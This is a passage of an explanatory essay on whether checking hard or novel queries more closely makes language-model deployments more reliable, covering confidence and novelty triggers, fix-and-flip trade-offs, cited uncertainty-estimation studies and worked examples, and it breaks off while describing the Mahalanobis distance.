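# Whether checking hard or novel queries more closely makes language-model deployments more reliable

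## The claim and the four premises it rests on

A large language model is a program that learns from text and generates new text. Companies deploy such models to answer customers, write software and give medical advice. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Many deployments therefore include checks, which are steps that accept, change or block an answer after the model has drafted it. Good checks take time and money, so operators seldom apply them to every answer. They use some signal of difficulty or unfamiliarity to choose which answers to check more closely. The claim behind this practice is that checking hard or novel queries more closely makes the whole deployment more reliable.

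### From draft to release

After the model drafts an answer to a query, the system applies a trigger, which consists of a signal and a threshold. The signal may be the model's stated confidence, the agreement among several drafts, or the distance between the query and a stored set of earlier queries. If the signal is on the safe side of the threshold, the system releases the draft unchanged. Otherwise the trigger flags the query, and the system runs further checks, escalates the query to a larger model or a person, or withholds the answer and shows a stock message. Verification intensity means the number and strength of the checks an answer gets.

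Some triggers need only the query, while others also need the draft. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys systems that divide queries among several models. Some of these systems choose a model from properties of the query before generating any text. Others wait for a first response and look at its token probabilities, a confidence score or a verifier's output, often using a simple threshold to decide whether to send the query to a larger model. Choosing a larger model at the outset, or letting a model reason longer before its first answer, draws on the same budget as checks but is not a check, because there is no draft yet to accept or block.

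Commercial systems follow this pattern. The delivery company DoorDash uses a cheap similarity measure to compare each draft from its driver-support chatbot with its help articles, and keeps a language-model evaluator as a second layer. It first tried a more sophisticated model as the guardrail but found it slow and prohibitively expensive. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a filter that scores how well a response rests on the customer's own documents and blocks any response below a set score. Another AWS service, Augmented AI, sends human reviewers either predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold or a random percentage of predictions. The second option is a random audit, a strong check on answers picked by chance, including answers that no trigger flagged. According to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026.

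Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out the form of the best rule of this sort. They assume that a weak check, such as a self-review, gives every draft a score between 0 and 1. This check uses few resources but is fallible. The system can also call a strong check on any draft, such as an expert's inspection, which is more trustworthy but uses more resources. They also assume that the score is calibrated, so that the strong check would pass 80% of the drafts that score 0.8. Under these assumptions, the best policy rejects drafts that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one, and calls the strong check for everything between.

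The thresholds depend on how bad each kind of error is compared with running a strong check. Suppose that releasing a wrong answer is as bad as running ten strong checks, and rejecting a right answer is as bad as running five. Releasing a draft with score *w* then has an expected loss of 10(1 − *w*) checks, which is less than the one check it avoids only if *w* is above 0.9. Rejecting the draft outright has an expected loss of 5*w* checks, which is less than one only if *w* is below 0.2. Drafts from 0.2 to 0.9 go to the strong check. Calibration alone is not enough to reduce the number of strong checks, because a score that always equals the average pass rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one draft from another. Kiyani and colleagues therefore add sharpness, meaning that scores often fall near 0 or 1. Without it, most drafts fall between the two thresholds, and the strong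 check runs nearly every time.

A system can also vary the strength of the weak check. The system in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) chose between two small models as weak verifiers, priced at a tenth and a fifth of a strong check. It applied the claim literally, favouring the cheaper verifier on easy problems and shifting towards the more expensive one on hard problems.

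### Checks from weak to strong

Checks differ most in the basis for their verdicts. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks them by where their standard comes from and what a pass guarantees. The lowest rank is a model labelling its own answer correct, and the highest is a formal system that can settle a question completely. The ranking is a conceptual proposal, and the usual checks fit it only roughly.

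Self-review, in which the model rereads its own draft, is the weakest check. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) used a careful version that prompted the model to construct at least two tests of its answer, such as substituting it into the equation or solving the problem another way, and to change the answer only if a test failed. But a model that misread the question the first time may misread it again. Repeated sampling puts the same question to the model several times and takes the most common answer. This exposes lucky guesses and slips, but a stable misconception produces the same wrong answer on every run.

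A second model has different training and may make different mistakes. Yin still places review by a second model at the bottom level with self-review, arguing that the second model is external to the first but not independent of it, since both generate errors in the same way. This argument is based on how the models work, and only measurement can show how often two models share their errors.

Retrieval compares the draft with documents. It catches invented facts if the documents are correct and cover the point. A language model often makes the comparison. For example, in one fact-checking tool that Yin classifies, search engines and code gather the evidence, and a model then reasons from it to a verdict.

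Running code gives a pass or fail result without relying on a model's judgment. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, note that language models can judge almost anything but make mistakes, while executable checks are reliable but limited in what they can test. For example, substituting a root into an equation confirms that root but doesn't show whether the solver missed another. The result also depends on the code's input. In Yin's own trials, a verifier that had passed all 42 of its unit tests still let errors through because the model under test gave it the wrong subproblems.

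A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so a proof that passes is correct. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the user wanted to know. In the most rigorous scheme that Yin reviewed, a language model wrote the formal statements.

Human experts come last because they can judge the whole answer in context, including whether it addresses the right problem. They still make mistakes, so their approval does not prove that an answer is correct. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans for real consultation cases. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had made, and they scored below many AI systems working alone. A specialist checking a finished draft may do better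 than these physicians, who were writing plans with a chatbot at hand.

### Reliability, and how an average hides it

Reliability here means the rate and severity of the wrong answers that a system releases. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, measures only the rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a formula from safety engineering in which risk is the probability of a violation times its expected severity. It gives low, medium and high severity the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With the same weights for wrong answers, a system that makes only low-severity errors, on 6% of queries, has a risk of 0.015. A system that makes only high-severity errors, on 3% of queries, has twice that risk, 0.03, even though it is more accurate. The paper also keeps safety out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well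 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine in an average.

They also note that accuracy cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. This matters for triggers, which can find the first system's failures but have no basis for finding the second's.

Language models that score well on tests of medical knowledge can still give unsafe advice. Wu and colleagues found that recommendations from such models could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. The rate of harm also varies with the kind of question. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a panel of language models rated 13.4% of one model's responses as critically harmful on a benchmark of clinical vignettes, against 2.9% on a benchmark of questions about research papers. The panel's members disagreed widely, and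 one scored social harm at about twice the panel's mean, so the difference between the benchmarks is better evidence than either percentage.

A comparison between two ways of checking is fair only if it also counts the answers each one blocks, because withholding an answer can cause harm. A system that answers nothing releases no wrong answers, but it is not useful. When Wu and colleagues scored the option of doing nothing, it had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model, and errors of omission made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors.

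Averages also mislead when used to judge checks. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies the search for rare valid solutions to research problems, where a check that rejects every candidate can score high accuracy and find nothing. The paper instead measures how many candidates an expert must read for each valid one. If one candidate in twenty is valid, an expert without help reads twenty. By the paper's formula, a filter that removes 60% of the invalid candidates and wrongly discards 5% of the valid ones reduces this to nine.

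### The four premises

The claim holds if four things are true:

1. Wrong answers cluster where the trigger fires.
2. Extra checks on flagged queries fix more answers than they break.
3. No other use of the same budget does better.
4. The trigger keeps working on inputs unlike those on which its designers tuned it.

Premise 1 is that signals of difficulty or novelty pick out wrong answers better than random selection would. Difficulty is how likely a given model is to answer a query wrongly, which can differ from how hard people find it. Novelty is how unlike a query is to the data used to train or tune the model or the trigger. Familiar queries can be hard and novel ones easy, so a signal for one is at best a rough guide to the other. Two numbers describe a trigger's quality. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that it does not flag. AUROC is the chance that its signal ranks a random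 wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, so a signal with an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Premise 2 concerns what happens after a query is flagged for closer checking. Dip and colleagues call it a helpful fix when a check turns a wrong answer right, and a harmful flip when it turns a right answer wrong. If harmful flips outnumber helpful fixes, closer checking lowers accuracy, however well the queries are chosen.

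Premise 3 is that selective checking improves reliability at least as much as spending the same money on alternatives, such as a larger model for every query or more reasoning before the first draft. If this is false, selective checking may still help, but the operator could get more reliability by spending the money on an alternative.

Premise 4 is the hardest to test in advance. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to tune a component and the data it receives in use, and novel queries by definition show such a difference. A trigger may then miss more wrong answers while the system's ordinary statistics look normal. This silent failure can make the other three premises stop holding after a successful launch.

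### One thousand answers

A small example shows how the first two premises work together. Suppose a model answers 1,000 queries and gets 100 wrong. Its trigger flags 200 answers, of which 70 are wrong and 130 right. The checks correct half of the flagged wrong answers and make a tenth of the flagged right ones wrong. That is 35 corrections and 13 new errors, which leaves 100 − 35 + 13 = 78 errors.

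| Policy | Answers checked | Helpful fixes | Harmful flips | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Check the 200 flagged answers | 200 | 35 | 13 | 78 |
| Check 200 answers picked by chance | 200 | 10 | 18 | 108 |
| Check all 1,000 answers | 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 140 |

The check is the same in every row, but its effect depends on the share of checked answers that are wrong. Among flagged answers that share is 35%, so the check fixes more answers than it breaks. Among the other 800 only 30 are wrong, fewer than 4%, so checking them too would fix 15 answers and break 77. The break-even point lies between these two shares and depends on the fix and flip rates.

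The trigger missed 30 errors, a miss rate of 30%, and even a perfect check on the flagged answers would leave those errors in place. If the 13 broken answers did on average three times the harm of the 35 repaired ones, the selective policy would raise total harm even though it lowered the error count.

The example assumes that checks fix wrong answers and flip right ones at the same rates everywhere, but real checks do not. Dip and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,319 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. In 38 cases the model hit its length limit before finishing. Self-review of every answer raised the number correct among those 38 from 6 to 20. Among the 1,281 finished attempts it lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%, a loss of about 14 answers, so overall accuracy stayed at 93.4%. Checking only the 3% of answers picked out by a trained trigger raised it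 to 94.5%. This is a large benefit, but much of it comes from catching attempts that were cut short, which are easy to spot, rather than from detecting subtle signs of difficulty.

Fix and flip rates also vary with the problem and with the model that wrote the draft. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that a problem's difficulty mainly affects whether a checking model recognises a correct solution, while the drafting model's strength affects how easily its errors can be found. Answers are flagged because the problems are hard, so rates measured on a mixed test set may not apply to them.

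### The reject option and learning to defer

The idea is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input, and a general relation between the system's error rate and its rejection rate. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) restates the usual setting, in which declining carries a fixed penalty *c*, a mistake carries a penalty of 1, and the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. If *c* is 0.2, the system should answer when it is 85% confident, because the expected penalty for answering is 0.15, and decline when it is 75% confident, because that penalty rises to 0.25.

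*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. This is an early form of the concern in premise 4, because estimates tend to be least accurate on inputs unlike the data they were based on.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) later distinguished two reasons for declining to answer. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, and novelty rejection covers inputs too different from the training examples. These correspond to hard and novel queries. The survey adds that a rejector that uses only the input is typically suited only to novelty rejection, whereas one that also uses the predictor's output can detect ambiguity.

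A reject option doesn't specify what happens to the rejected case. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) with pioneering the joint training of a predictor and a function that decides when to hand over a case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) then took into account the person who receives the case and named the approach learning to defer. In its example, a model that detects melanoma is unsure about a rare unpigmented form. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that form, the model should answer despite its doubt. The paper proves that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the downstream decision-maker has the same loss on every example, as a perfect oracle would.

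When all mistakes are equally bad, Mozannar and Sontag's resulting rule is to hand an input to the expert if the expert is at least as likely as the model to get it right. Kiyani and colleagues treat deciding when to call a strong check as an instance of the same problem. A trigger that measures only how doubtful the draft is leaves out half of that comparison, namely how well the check does on the queries where the model struggles.

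## What makes a query hard, and how a system can tell

A query can be "hard" in four senses: people find it difficult, the model in use often answers it wrongly, the model answered it wrongly this time, or the answer is wrong in a way that a particular check can repair. Premise 1 uses the third sense. Many signals measure something else, and they work as triggers for closer checking only to the extent that what they measure coincides with wrong answers.

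### Four meanings of "hard"

How difficult people find a query only loosely predicts whether models will get it wrong. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language and found a rank correlation of 0.52 between their scores, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation. The mismatch can be much larger on single questions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. Conversely, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed common words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time in word puzzles where people found them easily.

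Which questions are hard also depends on the model. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions with a hidden catch, such as whether to walk to a car wash, when the car has to be there too. The models that failed in the most similar ways were all weaker open models, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least typical. A list of questions that are hard for one model may therefore not fit another, so an operator who changes models needs to measure difficulty again.

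The lower the probability *p* that a model answers a query correctly, the harder the query is for that model. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) estimates *p* by running the model repeatedly from the same point and counting the right answers. The number of runs needed for a chance *C* of at least one right answer is log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up. For a 95% chance, that is 5 runs when *p* is 0.5 and 29 runs when *p* is 0.1. A deployed system can't measure *p* this way because it has no correct answers to check against, so it needs a proxy for *p*.

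Even a perfect measure of query difficulty would not show which individual answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers half of all queries correctly 90% of the time and the other half correctly 50% of the time. A signal that separated the two groups perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting wrong answers, because it would give right and wrong answers within each group the same score. Signals that use the answer itself can in principle do better.

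Whether a wrong answer can be repaired depends on the check as well as the answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) examined wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted the model from several points in each solution to see how often it still reached the right answer. They call a failure a capability gap if no more than about 10% of restarts from any point, including the beginning, succeeded. In a near miss, the right answer stayed within reach to the end. In the remaining cases, a single step put it out of reach. Capability gaps were the most common, and the right answer was within reach at the start of fewer than half of the wrong solutions. Trying again can rarely repair a capability gap, but a check that uses a calculator or an expert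 might.

The table shows how the four meanings can come apart. The cases are invented, though the first two follow the puzzle results above.

| Query and outcome | Hard for people | Hard for this model | Wrong this time | Repairable by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Dutch puzzle that people miss and the model solves on every run | Yes | No | No | Nothing to repair |
| A word puzzle whose answer is "papa"; the model usually misses it but found it this time | No | Yes | No | Nothing to repair |
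| A shop's Sunday hours; the model usually reads them correctly but copied Saturday's line, and the only check runs code | No | No | Yes | No |
| A school word problem that the model usually solves; it ran out of space this time, and the check is a second attempt | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No case can be repairable without also being wrong this time, so the last row shares that feature with the one above it.

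### Signals available before the answer

Some signals need only the query. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish such query-level scores from scores for a query together with one particular answer. A query classifier is a small model that gives a query-level score. To build one, the operator collects past queries and marks which of them the main model answered wrongly. The classifier turns the text of a query into a list of numbers *v* and computes

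probability of error = σ(*w* · *v* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training on the marked examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

A system could avoid the marking by asking a language model how hard a question looks, but these estimates are poor. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared them with how difficult students found test questions. The rank correlation was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for GPT-4.1, and the models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results. The estimates were also of difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for the model.

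A process reward model scores a solution step by step, and it can also score a question before the first step. Developers often interpret the score as the chance of reaching the right answer. Park and colleagues found that these scores tend to be too high, especially for weaker models and for harder, unfamiliar problems, which are the cases where a trigger is most needed. They retrained the output layer to predict a range instead of a single value. The lower end can be set so that the true chance of success should exceed it nine times out of ten, which gives the system a cautious estimate to base its decision on.

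A probe applies a similar formula to the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe can use only the states that follow the query, or also those from the reasoning and the answer. Subhnil and colleagues used the second approach, with a small neural network in place of the weighted sum. Like a classifier, a probe needs labelled examples, and it may not work on datasets other than the one it learned from.

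### Signals available after the answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability. If *pₜ* is the probability of token *t* in a draft of *T* tokens, the average token log-probability is (1/*T*) Σ log *pₜ*. Values near zero mean the model gave its own wording high probability. The average makes long and short drafts comparable, but it can hide a single doubtful fact. If a draft has 29 tokens with probability 0.99 and one, a date, with probability 0.1, its average is −0.09, about the same as if every token had probability 0.92. The sum, Σ log *pₜ*, keeps the full effect of the doubtful token, but it also makes long drafts look riskier.

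The top-two margin is the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the runner-up. It suits questions with a fixed list of options. A model that gives its top two options probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 has a margin of 0.03, so a small change in wording might reverse its choice.

A system can measure disagreement among repeated samples without access to the model's probabilities. One measure is the vote entropy, −Σ *fₖ* log *fₖ*, where *fₖ* is the share of samples that give answer *k*. It is zero when all samples agree. For ten samples, it is 0.80 if they split 7, 2 and 1, and it reaches its maximum of 2.30 if all ten differ.

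Vote entropy works for numbers and option letters but not for sentences, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning. A small language model checks whether each of two samples implies the other, and if so puts them in the same group. The probability *qₘ* of group *m* is the summed probability of its samples divided by the summed probability of all samples, and the semantic entropy is −Σ *qₘ* log *qₘ*. However, Kang and colleagues point out that some questions are ambiguous or have several valid answers. Samples for these questions will differ even if all are acceptable, so a trigger based on disagreement will flag right answers.

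Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is of its answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that this number may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's actual uncertainty. One method they review, DiNCo, also asks for the model's confidence in rival answers. If a model states 0.9 for its answer and 0.8 for a distinct answer that contradicts it, DiNCo divides 0.9 by their sum, 1.7, to get 0.53. It then averages this figure with the agreement among sampled answers.

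P(True) is the model's probability that its own answer is true, and it comes from a second call. The system prompts the model to judge whether the draft answer to the question is true or false, then computes *t* / (*t* + *f*) from the probabilities *t* and *f* of the tokens for "True" and "False". This self-review acts as a trigger rather than a check, since it produces a score and leaves the draft unchanged.

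Run data describe how a run went, including the length of the draft and whether the model hit its length limit. These signals are crude but can predict errors well. In the GSM8K experiment by Dip and colleagues, flagging only the 3% of attempts that hit the limit would have caught about 37% of all wrong answers.

The signals differ widely in cost and in the access they need:

| Signal | Extra cost per query | What it needs |
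|---|---|---|
| Query classifier | One run of a small model | Labelled past queries |
| Hidden-state probe | Very little | Hidden states and labelled past answers |
| Token log-probability, top-two margin | Almost nothing | Token probabilities |
| Vote entropy | Typically 5 to 10 extra drafts | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | The same drafts, plus up to 90 comparisons by a small model for 10 drafts | Text and token probabilities |
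| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Text only |
| P(True) | One short call, or about 10 if the system must count written replies | Token probabilities, or text only |
| Run data | Nothing | The system's own records |

Which signals of difficulty an operator can use often depends on their access to the model. Wang and Zhang note that many commercial models are available only through interfaces that hide token probabilities and hidden states. Operators of those models have to rely on query classifiers, samples, stated confidence and run data.

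### How well the signals find wrong answers on familiar data

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the trigger flagged 200 answers and caught 70 of the 100 errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, this requires an AUROC of about 0.87. Flagging 200 answers would catch about 50 errors at an AUROC of 0.75 and about 30 at 0.6, compared with 20 if the answers were flagged at random. With the fix and flip rates in that example, checking the flagged answers would leave 90 errors at an AUROC of 0.75 but 102 at 0.6, which is more than the original 100. At those rates, checking reduces errors only if the AUROC is above about 0.63, so checking can add errors even when the trigger is better than chance.

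Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 signals on four tasks and three open models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. In one task, human annotators had marked statements that the supplied documents did not support. In the other three, a larger language model judged short factual answers, long factual answers, and whether the tested model declined to describe things that do not exist. The table gives the AUROC of five of the signals, averaged over the three models.

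| Signal | Faithfulness to documents | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Declining false premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Average log-probability | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and in some cases it was reversed. Even the best of the 46 signals averaged only about 0.75 on short answers and 0.65 on long ones. For the larger Llama model on the document task, answer length alone scored 0.75, higher than every uncertainty signal. Longer answers contained more unsupported statements, and the rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest.

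The best signal also changed with the task. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model and changed the task, the rankings of the signals barely agreed, averaging 0.09 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same order. When they changed the model and kept the task, agreement was higher, at 0.30 to 0.71. An operator therefore can't pick a trigger from a published ranking unless the ranking comes from a similar task. Using more computation didn't guarantee a better signal either. The summed log-probability, which takes almost no extra computation, ranked answers in much the same order as two more elaborate leading signals.

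These models are old and small, and they got 86% to 93% of the evaluated short answers wrong. Few operators would deploy a model with that error rate. The tasks also measure hallucination, which differs from error because a statement can be true even if the supplied documents don't support it.

P(True) did much better in some other tests. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested it on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability and then judged its own choice. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, the AUROC was 0.886 with P(True), compared with 0.555 with average log-probability. An operator who allows at most 10% of released answers to be wrong could release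 46% of the system's answers using P(True), but less than 1% using average log-probability.

Part of this gain comes from a weak baseline. The summed log-probability, which needs no second call, reached 0.753 for the same model and would let a system release 33% of answers. On TruthfulQA it did better than the self-check, with 0.742 against 0.667. The comparison is not exact, because the summed score sometimes selects a different option and Phalod evaluated it on the options it selected.

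The self-check could be misleading for weaker models. On TruthfulQA, replacing average log-probability with P(True) lowered the AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363 for TinyLlama and from 0.614 to 0.494 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. The wording of the self-check also mattered. A prompt that asked Qwen-1.5B to audit the answer gave an AUROC of 0.620, compared with 0.548 for the default prompt.

A likely explanation is that a self-check, like repeated sampling, catches slips but not misconceptions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 80% of runs but slips on this one. A self-check will probably reject the wrong answer, because the model's training favours the right one. Now suppose a popular myth was so common in the training text that the model repeats it on 95% of runs. The answer will seem safe by every signal from the model, because the myth has a high log-probability, the samples agree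 on it, and the self-check uses the same learned association that produced it. If the myths are also more familiar to the model than the truths it gets right, wrong answers score higher than right ones and the AUROC falls below 0.5.

Phalod offers this as an interpretation, not a proven mechanism, because the two benchmarks differ in several other ways. The models' weakness may also explain some of the results. TinyLlama answered only 26.5% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. The DeepSeek model comes from a family that reasons at length, but the test scored its answer options without letting it reason. It got 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, little better than guessing among four options, and its self-check was no better than chance there too.

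Results from 2026 on larger models are better but still uneven. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that use only the model's text, on models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. No method was best under all conditions, but methods that combined several signals did well under most.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, show more clearly why combining helps. They tested three open models that reason before answering, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 17 sets of questions. Their combined signal gives equal weight to the share of samples that agree with the most common answer and the average confidence stated in those samples. In mathematics, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.713 with one sample and 0.814 with eight, while agreement alone reached 0.794 with eight. The combination reached 0.842 with only two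 samples and 0.884 with eight. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone sorts the answers into two groups, and stated confidence then ranks the answers within each group. However, the second sample requires another full run of reasoning.

With eight samples, the combined signal averaged 0.820 in the sciences and 0.770 in the humanities, but only 0.681 in law. Premise 1 therefore holds well for these models on mathematics, where the combined signal matches the trigger in the example of 1,000 answers. In law, the signal is barely above the break-even point. Del and colleagues suggest the difference arises because developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics, where a program can mark the answers.

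Stated confidence on its own is still a weak signal, even in some recent commercial models. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) measured its AUROC on mathematics at 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper's method, which combines written reasoning with hidden states, reached 0.878 after training on one of the three mathematics test datasets. All three commercial models are cheaper versions, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

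A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a low miss rate, because the miss rate also depends on the threshold. The probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained to predict whether an answer is right had an AUROC of 0.81 on both Qwen3 models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. When the researchers flagged only answers that the probe rated as more likely wrong than right, this left unflagged 47% of the 8-billion-parameter model's near misses, 81% of the solutions that a single step had put out of reach, and about the same share of the capability gaps. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors, but it would also flag more right answers, which the check might then turn into wrong ones.

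## What makes a query novel, and how a system can tell

Most signals of difficulty measure the model's uncertainty, so they miss errors the model makes with confidence. Some of those errors concern subjects that barely appeared in its training data. A novelty signal can catch some of these because it compares the query with earlier data.

### Novel compared with what

A query is novel only relative to a reference set, the collection of text that counts as familiar. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which an input *x* is out of distribution when *p*(*x*), the probability density of the reference data at *x*, is below a threshold ε. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test examples pass. A trigger with this setting flags about 5% of ordinary queries as novel.

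Whether a query is novel depends on what it is compared with. It is novel to the model if it is unlike the model's training text. Operators can rarely measure this, because developers seldom release that text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a proxy, treating characters from well-known fiction as familiar and specially invented names as unfamiliar.

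A query is new to the trigger if it is unlike the examples developers used to tune it. These examples are far fewer than those in the model's training data, so a query can resemble the training data and still be new to the trigger. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes to tell famous names from made-up ones in four Polish language models. Probes trained on one kind of name, such as athletes, mostly worked on other kinds too. The large drops in performance involved cities, where the question began with "what is" instead of "who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for writers and cities, probes trained on writers told famous cities from made-up ones with an AUROC of at least 0.999.

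One kind of novel query concerns events after the model's training ended. A detector may notice new names that these events introduce, but some events only change the answer to an old question. "Who runs this company?" reads the same before and after a new chief executive takes over, so comparing its wording with the training text can't show that the answer has changed.

Novelty and difficulty can occur separately, as these invented examples show:

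| | The model usually answers correctly | The model often answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | "What is the capital of France?" | "Name a paper by this famous researcher", when the model has learned the name but not the papers |
| **Novel** | "Shorten this memo", with a memo written this morning | "Who won last night's match?", with no access to the news |

A trigger that uses only novelty flags the memo, which needs no extra check, and releases the answer about the researcher, which does.

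The most dangerous queries are unfamiliar ones that look familiar, because they can get past both novelty triggers and confidence triggers. Their wording seems ordinary, and the model answers confidently from what it learned about something else. For example, when asked who runs a company, it might name the previous chief executive. A small change of wording can have the same effect. A question about a film called *20 Angry Men* looks almost the same as one about *12 Angry Men*, and an answer describing the real film would be convincing.

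### Likelihood and perplexity

The most direct way to detect novelty is to use a model's own probabilities. Perplexity turns the average token log-probability into a number that rises as the text becomes less predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *pₜ*).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A system can compute perplexity for the query or for the answer.

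Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested the perplexity of a model's answers as a novelty score. They trained the model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it other texts. AUROC here measures how well the score separates unfamiliar texts from familiar ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones. Perplexity reached 0.80 to 0.91 on forum posts and chat dialogues, but only 0.424 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. That is worse than chance, because the model gave its summaries of these articles higher probability than its summaries of BBC articles. One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

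Image models have the same problem. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on photographs of dogs, trucks and horses gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), this happens particularly when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the training data.

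Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed as an explanation that the most probable inputs need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but it will almost certainly never occur, because there are vastly more sequences with about 600 heads. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would accept all heads as familiar.

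Their remedy is to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as unusually low. It worked in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed, but it can't catch foreign data whose likelihood falls within the usual range.

Another remedy is to compare two models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a score based on the ratio between a text's likelihood under a pretrained model and its likelihood under a version fine-tuned on the familiar data. Simple text gets a high likelihood from both models, so its simplicity has little effect on the ratio.

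### Distance to familiar examples

Other detectors measure how far a query lies from familiar examples in the model's hidden states. The Mahalanobis method has three steps:

1. Run the familiar examples through the model and average each one's hidden states into a single vector.
2. Compute the mean *μ* of these vectors and their covariance matrix *S*, which records how much they vary in each direction.
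3. Turn the new query into a vector *z* in the same way and compute *d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*).

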